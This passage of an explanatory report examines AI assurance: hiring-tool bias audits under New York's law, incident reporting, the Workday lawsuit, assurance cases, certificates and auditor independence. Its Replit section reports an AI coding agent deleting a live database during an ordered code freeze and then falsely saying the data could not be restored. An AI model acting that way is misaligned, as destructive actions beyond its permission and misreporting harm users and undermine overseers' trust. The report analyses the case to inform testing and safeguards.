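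Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a case that costs the employer far more than the city's fine. Several auditors told Groves and her colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. They suspect that employers are withholding unfavourable results, but can't prove it from their data.

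That figure of about 2% is a share of ratios, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the later finding of 53%, which is a share of audits. The reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, about half of such reports would include at least one low ratio.

The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and neither can make applicants state their race. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists data requirements and data reliability among the main problems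 in building software for these audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, an auditing firm, and most of the evidence from auditors comes from people who sell the service. Even so, many of the auditors interviewed told Groves and colleagues that the four-fifths rule was a flawed target, which they had to address because their clients cared about it.

### The Comptroller's audit and its aftermath

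In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, DLA Piper reports. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. They write for DCI, whose own audits are among those published under the law.

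Nobody has yet confirmed the 17 possible breaches, and one company may account for several of them. Still, the comparison shows that DCWP's check was superficial. The check also covered only companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed as having published an audit, so it left out employers that had posted nothing, which may have committed the more serious breaches.

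DCWP has relied mainly on complaints, and the Comptroller found that complaints seldom reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool assessed them. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are obeying the law.

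DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to look for unreported violations, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, though it may review some. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to start investigations itself. The Comptroller disagreed, so the department's approach seems to reflect its own choice as much as any legal limit.

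Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare. In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for more frequent investigations and higher penalties. That August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) cited the gaps in the city's enforcement and a new Illinois law in a legal note. The Illinois law prohibits discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, which New York's audit law does not do. The city has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, through the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). The study would add most to existing evidence if it covered employers that have never published an audit.

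## Incident reports and failure investigations

Bias audits measure what the law requires. An incident report describes something that went wrong in use, so it can reveal a kind of failure that no tester had thought of. It may also describe the cause, which an impact ratio can't show.

### Where the reports come from

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of press articles and other reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that adds AI-written summaries and labels to news articles. Companies post notices about their own faults and occasionally explain the faults. Lawsuits put documents and sworn testimony on the record.

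One entry in the AI Incident Database includes The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), about laboratory tests of facial recognition in the UK's Police National Database. Another, listed on the database's *SaaStr* page, concerns a coding agent that deleted one customer's data. Each entry counts as one incident, although police run thousands of face searches a month. The coding agent entry has five reports, while the police entry has two. The police entry records a test result, with no known victim. Police and crime commissioners told The Guardian that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this to luck.

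Automatic labelling introduces further mistakes. OECD's *Essex Police Suspends Live Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias* cites "studies" that found the bias, but only one of the two found a significant difference. The label also cites a mistaken intervention as evidence of harm from that difference, although the difference was in correct identifications. The OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views, and they are most useful for finding the original articles.

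### Why a count of reports is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. Incident databases rarely know how often people used a system, and they learn of only some of the failures. The number of reports is roughly

uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

The number of incident reports about a system doesn't measure its error rate, because it also depends on how widely the system is used and how many of its mistakes are reported. Suppose one résumé screener handles 10 million résumés and gets 0.1% wrong, while another handles 100,000 and gets 1% wrong. The first makes 10,000 mistakes and the second makes 1,000. If the press reports one mistake in 1,000, the first screener has ten reports and the second has one, although the second's error rate is ten times as high. A rise in reports from one year to the next could likewise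 come from wider use or more press attention.

Newspapers prefer failures that are dramatic, easy to explain or connected to a famous company. They seldom hear about it when a screening system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. A single well-documented incident can still prove that a failure is possible and show testers how to reproduce it.

### Infrastructure faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, traced the problem to the servers and software that run the models.

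| Fault | Dates | Models affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August to 4 September, with some platforms fixed later | Sonnet 4 | Some ordinary requests went to servers configured for very long inputs |
| Wrong server setting | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
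| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word |

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers made it much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect that many users because each sends many messages. At an error rate of 1% per conversation, 30% of users would encounter the fault within 36 conversations.

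The compiler bug had a longer history. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and parts of Anthropic's software rounded these numbers differently, so the most likely word could differ from one part to another. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most likely words.

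Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked answers by hand and released changes to small groups first. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

A daily test of 400 fixed questions on the live service would have caught the routing error only after it grew. About three questions would have gone to the wrong servers at first, and 64 if the test ran in the worst hour. If a quarter of those answers got worse, the tester would have seen, on average, less than one extra error at the start and 16 at the peak. The tester would also have had to ask each question in a separate conversation, because the service tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.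 Comparing the server that handled each request with the one that should have handled it could have exposed the error on the first day, without anyone judging an answer.

Searching for unexpected characters would have been a good way to catch the wrong server setting, since English answers almost never contain Thai by accident. If one answer in 1,000 was corrupted, a check of 3,000 answers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic has since added this kind of test. To find the compiler bug, engineers could have compared the fast method's results with those of an exact method on the same numbers. But they might still have missed it, because the bug appeared only in certain configurations and could change when debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to the exact method and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

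A company whose résumé screener used Sonnet 4 would have seen no change in the model's name or version. Staying on a dated version therefore protects a deployer from a change of model but not from server faults. Exposure also depended on how the company accessed the model. On Amazon's service, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The account is unusually informative because it gives the share of requests that encountered a fault, but nobody knows how many answers were worse as a result. It is also Anthropic's own account, and the evidence it published doesn't let outsiders check its claim that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. The dates do agree to within a day with the status notices that Willison (2025) quoted at the time. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists Opus 3 as affected, while the later account says only that it could have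 been.

### The Replit database deletion

Replit is a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app and had ordered a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Tom's Hardware, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

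SaaStr blames the set-up as well as the agent. The agent had direct access to the live database while it was developing the app, and Lemkin had not realised that the development and live versions shared one database. He had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but the warnings were only text for the model to process, and nothing in the software blocked a destructive command.

TechTarget notes that the agent then falsely told Lemkin he couldn't restore the database. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback function that covered database changes. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback himself and recovered the data, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive that credits the company with the recovery. The AI Incident Database's title for the incident still refers to a "Loss of Production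 Data".

Many articles quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" after a query came back empty. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such an explanation when asked, and it need not match what led to the commands. An investigator would learn more from a log of the commands, the agent's permissions and what the database returned.

A permission test would have found the main fault in minutes. The tester would have tried to change a harmless record in the live database from a development session, and the change would have gone through when it should have been blocked. Practising a restore would have shown that the rollback worked. Fault injection on a disposable copy, with empty query results and a freeze in force, might have triggered the deletion, but clean runs would have proved little. If the agent issued a destructive command in one session in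 1,000, a tester would have had a 74% chance of seeing none in 300 sessions. A benchmark that scores only whether the finished app works would have missed the problem.

California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a refund and a post-mortem. The company also began separating the development and live databases, a change that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes as in beta at the time. According to Replit's current documentation, development changes no longer directly modify live data. Separating the databases is a better remedy than firmer instructions because it doesn't depend on the model following them.

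### The Workday lawsuit

Nobody has yet established a fault in the Workday case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its hiring tools. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which retells a Reuters report, the plaintiffs allege that the tools learn from employers' existing staff and so repeat past bias. They also allege that a detail such as a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, can reveal an applicant's race. Workday denies this and says that its customers decide whom to reject.

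The court's rulings in 2026 concern which claims may continue and what evidence the plaintiffs can have.

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Job applicants can bring age claims based on a tool's unequal effects, without proving intent |
| 29 May | Workday can withhold its bias tests and its customers' applicant data, but must produce reports on its own workforce |
| 22 June | Claims under California law can proceed, as can one that the tools penalise signs of illness, such as gaps in employment |
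| July | Workday does not possess its customers' applicant data, even though the data sit on its servers |

HR Dive (2026) covers the March ruling, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) covers the June ruling. Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026) explains an earlier distinction that may decide much of the case. Workday can be liable for what its own AI does, but if an employer sets its own criteria, the software is more like a spreadsheet and the choice is the employer's.

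Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that its bias test results are privileged because its lawyers selected the data and used the findings to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues, who write for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to arrange their testing the same way. This is sensible legal advice, but if vendors follow it, buyers and regulators will see fewer test results. The court ordered Workday to produce its workforce reports because Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants. These reports may show gaps between groups, but not what caused them.

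The case has also produced a count of how often the software was used, which is rare. A Workday witness testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one per 13 applications. An applicant with that average chance of an offer at each job would get 100 rejections in a row about once in 2,700 times. For an applicant with a 2% chance at each job, it would happen 13% of the time, so a run of rejections doesn't by itself show discrimination. The count covers all applications, including those that the AI features didn't score.

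Workday's reply has a similar weakness. In November it asked the court to refuse a class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail everywhere, so both sets of employers would look alike even if the features lowered some applicants' chances. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants, by age, with each feature on and off. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained don't include it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

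Testers could run matched pairs of applications through Workday's actual features to see whether a Morehouse degree or a two-year gap in employment lowers a score. Gao and colleagues tested general-purpose models instead. A vendor's own test would miss the effect of each employer's settings, and the bias audits that New York City requires don't have to cover age or disability. To find an effect on older applicants, an employer would have to record ages, compare outcomes, and separate the software's influence from the recruiter's.

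### What a good investigation contains

Aviation has the best-developed practice. Under international rules, the sole aim of an accident investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. In the United States an independent board, separate from the aviation regulator, collects the flight recorders and wreckage, establishes the sequence of events, identifies contributing causes and publishes its findings. It addresses each recommendation to a particular organisation and tracks the reply. The law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to fear them. In the Workday case, by contrast, a company has reason not to share its test results, because they could later help someone sue it.

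An AI system needs the equivalent of a flight recorder. For each decision, the deployer should keep the input, the prompt, the model version, the settings, every tool call and its result, the output and what a person did with it. Anthropic's faults are a reason to record which server handled the request as well. These logs contain private information, so the deployer also needs rules on who may open them after a failure.

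An investigator can use these records to replay the failure, check that the repair prevents it, and search for other cases that nobody reported. This search matters most for silent failures. If a company investigates one applicant's complaint and finds that its résumé screener rejected them because their file was blank, it should look for every other blank file and reopen those applications. The report should give the number of uses as well as the number of failures, and state which possible causes the investigators could not rule out.

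Anthropic's account does much of this, but the company investigated itself. The aviation industry also learns from near misses, which pilots and others can report confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. A deployer could copy this cheaply by letting recruiters report, without penalty, bad scores that they only just caught in time.

### Duties to report

Most AI failures carry no legal duty to report. The European Union's AI Act creates one for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a case of discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. The provider must investigate, and must tell the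 authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

These rules were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The reporting deadlines start only when the provider learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its system may have nothing to report. A coding agent such as Replit's would not normally count as high-risk, so the rules would not usually cover it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents, but several weeks of slightly worse answers would probably not count as serious.

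Older safety laws cover AI in some industries. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Since 2021 the road safety regulator has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It warns that the figures are not adjusted for how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they drive, so a company may report more crashes because it has more cars.

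## Assurance cases, certificates and independent assessors

After testing a system, checking it for bias and reading the incident reports, a deployer still has to decide whether the system is fit to use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision. It states a claim about the system, divides the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, and records what could prove each one wrong.

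Engineers developed the method for dangerous industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the UK began to require a safety case from the operator of every offshore platform. Operators now had to argue, with evidence, that they had controlled the risks, not just follow a list of rules.

### A case for a customer-service agent

Suppose an online retailer receives 500 refund requests a day and wants an AI agent to decide them. The retailer might claim that, from January to June, this configuration of the agent is fit to decide English-language requests for up to $100, with staff handling the rest. The retailer specifies the configuration, task, limit and period because evidence from other conditions may not support the claim. The results in the table are invented.

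| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | What would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2% of decisions break the refund policy | The agent silently decided 2,000 live requests, and reviewers found 24 errors (1.2%) | The trial ran in October, before the holiday returns | 20 or more errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 |
| No refund exceeds $100 or goes to the wrong account | The payment software blocks such refunds, and 50 attempts to get round it failed | A customer might split a large refund into small ones | One such refund |
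| A Black-sounding name changes the refund rate by less than one point | In 4,000 matched pairs, 34 favoured the White name and 26 the Black name | The agent may respond to dialect, which the test held constant | A gap of one point or more in a repeat test |
| The agent passes a request to staff when its data are incomplete | It did so in all 300 runs with planned faults | Real faults may look different | One decision based on an incomplete record |
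| Reviewers catch at least 80% of the agent's errors | They caught 27 of 30 errors that a manager had planted | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | A missed monthly check, or a catch rate below 80% in a repeat test |

The limit of 20 errors would rarely cause a false alarm. If the true error rate stayed at 1.2%, a monthly sample of 1,000 would reach the limit about once in 50 months. If the rate rose to 3%, the sample would reach the limit about 98% of the time.

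The sub-claim about payments relies on a software block because repeated runs could not establish it. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%, which could still mean a bad payment every two days at 500 requests a day.

The sub-claims also depend on one another. If reviewers catch 90% of errors and found 24, the agent probably made about 27, an error rate of 1.3%. But 30 planted errors is a small sample, and the true catch rate could be as low as 74%. The upper end of the 95% interval for the agent's error rate would then rise from 1.7% to 2.3%, above the retailer's limit. If the manager planted 300 errors and the reviewers caught 270, the lowest plausible catch rate would be about 86%, and the upper end would fall just below 2%. The retailer would learn more from further tests of its reviewers than from running the agent on more requests.

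Confidence in the whole claim is lower than confidence in any part of it. If the retailer is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims, the chance that all of them hold is 77% (0.95⁵) if the doubts are independent, and 75% in the worst case. In 2017 two NASA researchers reviewed more elaborate ways of calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they can give implausible results. A list of unresolved doubts is probably more useful to the decision-maker than an overall percentage.

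The case may also lack a sub-claim it needs. For example, an agent that made correct decisions but explained the policy wrongly could satisfy every row of the table. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel.

A more general objection is that people who write assurance cases usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger. The retailer can reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to write the column of doubts, and by setting the conditions for withdrawal before launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise ties test results to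 decisions such as deployment or rollback, and calls for auditors to be able to examine the tests, thresholds and grading rules.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews and a way of correcting problems. An outside certifier examines the records and interviews staff before issuing a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a check each year.

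The standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum impact ratio. A company whose résumé screener misses 40% of qualified applicants could hold the certificate if it had measured the rate, assessed the risk and planned a response. Essex Police held the certificate before the field study was published showing that its face recognition system found only half of the people it was looking for. That finding doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers the force's management rather than the system's performance.

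For the retailer, a certificate would be reasonable evidence that someone is responsible for the monthly checks, but it would provide no evidence about the 1.2%. A buyer should also ask which activities the certificate covers, since an organisation can have only some of its activities certified.

Accreditation officially confirms that a body is competent and impartial enough to certify, test or inspect others. In September 2025 DSIT reported that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was piloting accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

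Some services examine the AI system itself. The British Standards Institution tests algorithms, models and datasets, and uses an international standard on bias to keep its measurements consistent. A newer American service combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with a separate certification called AIUC-1. The combination adds quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. A vendor that updates its model monthly could still change it two or three times between tests. Slower schemes would have more trouble keeping up with such updates. DSIT cites a survey that found approval under a certification scheme for secure computer products took six months to a year on average.

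*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), published by the Digital Trust Council, which argues for certification based on outcomes, makes the economic case for it. If buyers can't distinguish a good system from a bad one with the same marketing, they discount every seller's claims, and careful developers can't recover what they spend on safety. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

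A certificate helps these buyers only if bad systems fail to get it. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied an early privacy seal for websites and found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from it. Certificates based on outcomes would be harder to get, but the people who write them would first have to agree on which outcomes to measure and how.

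### Interviews and pilots

Most of the direct evidence on assurance practice comes from small interview studies and pilots. Kim and colleagues designed one of the more complete processes. An assessor interviews people in up to six roles, from leaders to affected communities, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the system's life on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. The final report gives one of four verdicts:

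1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

Making poor access a verdict in its own right is sensible, because a company can't earn a pass by withholding records.

The trial of this process is weaker evidence than it may appear. Four of the 11 people interviewed had worked on a document-tagging tool that the company had already withdrawn. The researchers used those interviews to design their grading scheme, so the tool was not an independent test of it. Six outside experts, recruited through the researchers' contacts and referrals, then judged the process after a ten-minute presentation, without having used it. Some of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services.

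Even so, the interviews revealed practical problems. Three successive teams had developed the housing tool, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before. Assessors therefore need to start early or rely on good records. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" accepting third-party assurance, partly because internal teams know the business better.

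Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about trusting AI in software development. Three teams of researchers, in Sweden, Italy and the United States, chose people from a wide range of industries, including telecommunications, defence, banking and government. They describe each organisation on eight dimensions with five levels each but, unlike Kim and colleagues, don't treat a higher level as better. They hypothesise that controls should match the authority given to the AI, since too little control is dangerous and too much causes needless delay.

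Two interviews illustrate the range. A software architect for driver-assistance systems aimed for no more than one failure per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure, so the architect has to rely on design as well as testing. An official in a national ministry said that 94% of its staff used generative AI daily while the policies were still being prepared. These are individual accounts from a sample chosen for variety, so they don't show how common either situation is, and the researchers leave their hypothesis for others to test.

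Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, pairing 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants reported that the risks that mattered depended on the deployer's situation, that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand, and that testers often had to examine steps inside an application as well as its final output. They also advised checking AI graders against human judgement. Unlike most studies of assurance, the pilot tested real applications, but its lessons were reported by the participants themselves and it had no comparison group.

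### Whether assessors reach the same verdict

None of these studies gave one system to several assessors and compared their verdicts. Three of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed thought that assessors' skills, judgements or information needs could lead to errors. Two of the researchers agreed closely when they separately labelled the themes in three interviews, but that is little evidence that they would give a system the same grade.

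A suitable study would need to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two assessors each examine 50 systems, each pass 40 of them, and agree on 40 verdicts, or 80%. If they had handed out their passes at random, they would still have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.38.

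Perfect agreement would score 1, so these assessors agree much less than the 80% suggests.

Assessors of AI systems could easily disagree as much as the agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance, because they too choose what to include and how to measure it. Researchers who compared six of these agencies found that correlations between their scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. More than half of the disagreement arose because the agencies measured the same thing differently, and most of the rest because they included different things.

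Testing laboratories deal with this problem by measuring identical samples and comparing results. AI assessors could similarly each test a copy of the retailer's agent containing the same planted faults. The comparison would show how many faults each assessor found, and whether those who found the same faults reached the same conclusion.

### Who pays the assessor

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, distinguish three degrees of independence. A first-party assessor works for the company under assessment, a second-party assessor has a contract with it, and a third-party assessor has no such contract. Kim and colleagues call anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system a third party. An auditor on contract to the company would therefore be second-party under Groves and colleagues' definition but third-party under Kim and colleagues', so a buyer who reads "third-party"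 in a report should ask whether the company paid the assessor.

Payment can affect what auditors report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories in a two-year experiment, researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment made several changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than repeating a judgement about an AI system.

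The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor. But the fee scheme would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result might not join.

Firms that sell assessments tend to prefer professional rules to central assignment. Desai (2026), who heads one such firm, argues in *Schellman CEO* that assessors should disclose commercial relationships, follow defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent review. Desai also warns of a conflict of interest when assessors examine controls they helped to design, and notes that expensive assessments could exclude smaller developers. The proposals are reasonable, though Schellman would benefit from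 rules that favour already accredited firms.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, sees both advantages and risks in outside assessment. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring different expertise, but that it is notoriously hard to build tests that measure what assessors intend. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a bad system of assessment could protect companies more than people, and cites New York City's audit law as an example of overly narrow scope. The group's earlier *Assessing AI* (2025) calls for some assessors to be free to choose what they investigate and how they describe the results, a freedom that paid auditors with fixed contracts seldom have.

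### Access

An assessor's access can range from a company's documents to the inner workings of its model. According to DSIT, companies hesitate to share trade secrets, and some have no organised records to share. They may also create a security risk by sharing more than the assessor needs. The UK government has asked a group of professional and standards bodies to work out what information each kind of assessment requires. For the retailer's agent, complete decision logs and the ability to run new test requests would probably be more useful than the model's internal numbers.

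Assessors also need secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without it, outsiders can't fully trust an assessor's independence or results. For instance, a developer that sees the test questions beforehand could tune its system to answer them. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for running tests without exposing confidential material.

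Access alone doesn't guarantee a useful finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that the access AI companies have promised produces useful results. If the retailer chose which logs its assessor could read, for example, the assessor might see thousands of decisions but none of the disputed ones. A random sample drawn by the assessor would be better evidence, even if much smaller.

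### Who accredits the assessors

DSIT considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. It decided to begin with individuals, because there are still few AI standards and firms offer very different services. The first steps are a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need. Formal certification may follow, perhaps starting with auditors. DSIT found that existing certificates in AI assurance were of uncertain quality and that no UKAS-accredited body issued any of them.

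Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts, who broadly agreed that assessors need technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk. The interviewees disagreed about who should certify assessors, and some doubted that certificates would make assessors' work more consistent. Interface, a European think tank, wants the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme, whereas the Federation of American Scientists wants its clearinghouse to do so.

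Certifying individual assessors is the easiest of these options to start, but even a well-qualified assessor has a reason to please the client who pays them. Accreditation can address conflicts of interest directly if the accrediting body inspects finished assessments and can remove firms that do poor work.

### The law and the White House accord

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state in the instructions the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the provider can achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. The Act sets no numerical minimum, and the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance without an outside body.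 An employer that uses a different threshold from the one in the provider's tests would still have to measure its own error rates.

The Commission's proposal to delay the Act's incident-reporting rules would also delay these duties, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Providers should check the latest consolidated text before relying on these dates. A refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

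In the United States, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

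1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The text leaves open turning the steps into law. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. The outside auditor's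 job is to judge the developer's controls, so the retailer would not learn from a good report how often its own agent wrongly refuses a refund.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The requirement does not cover businesses that build hiring tools or refund agents with those developers' models. SB 315 is also separate from the state's law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment.
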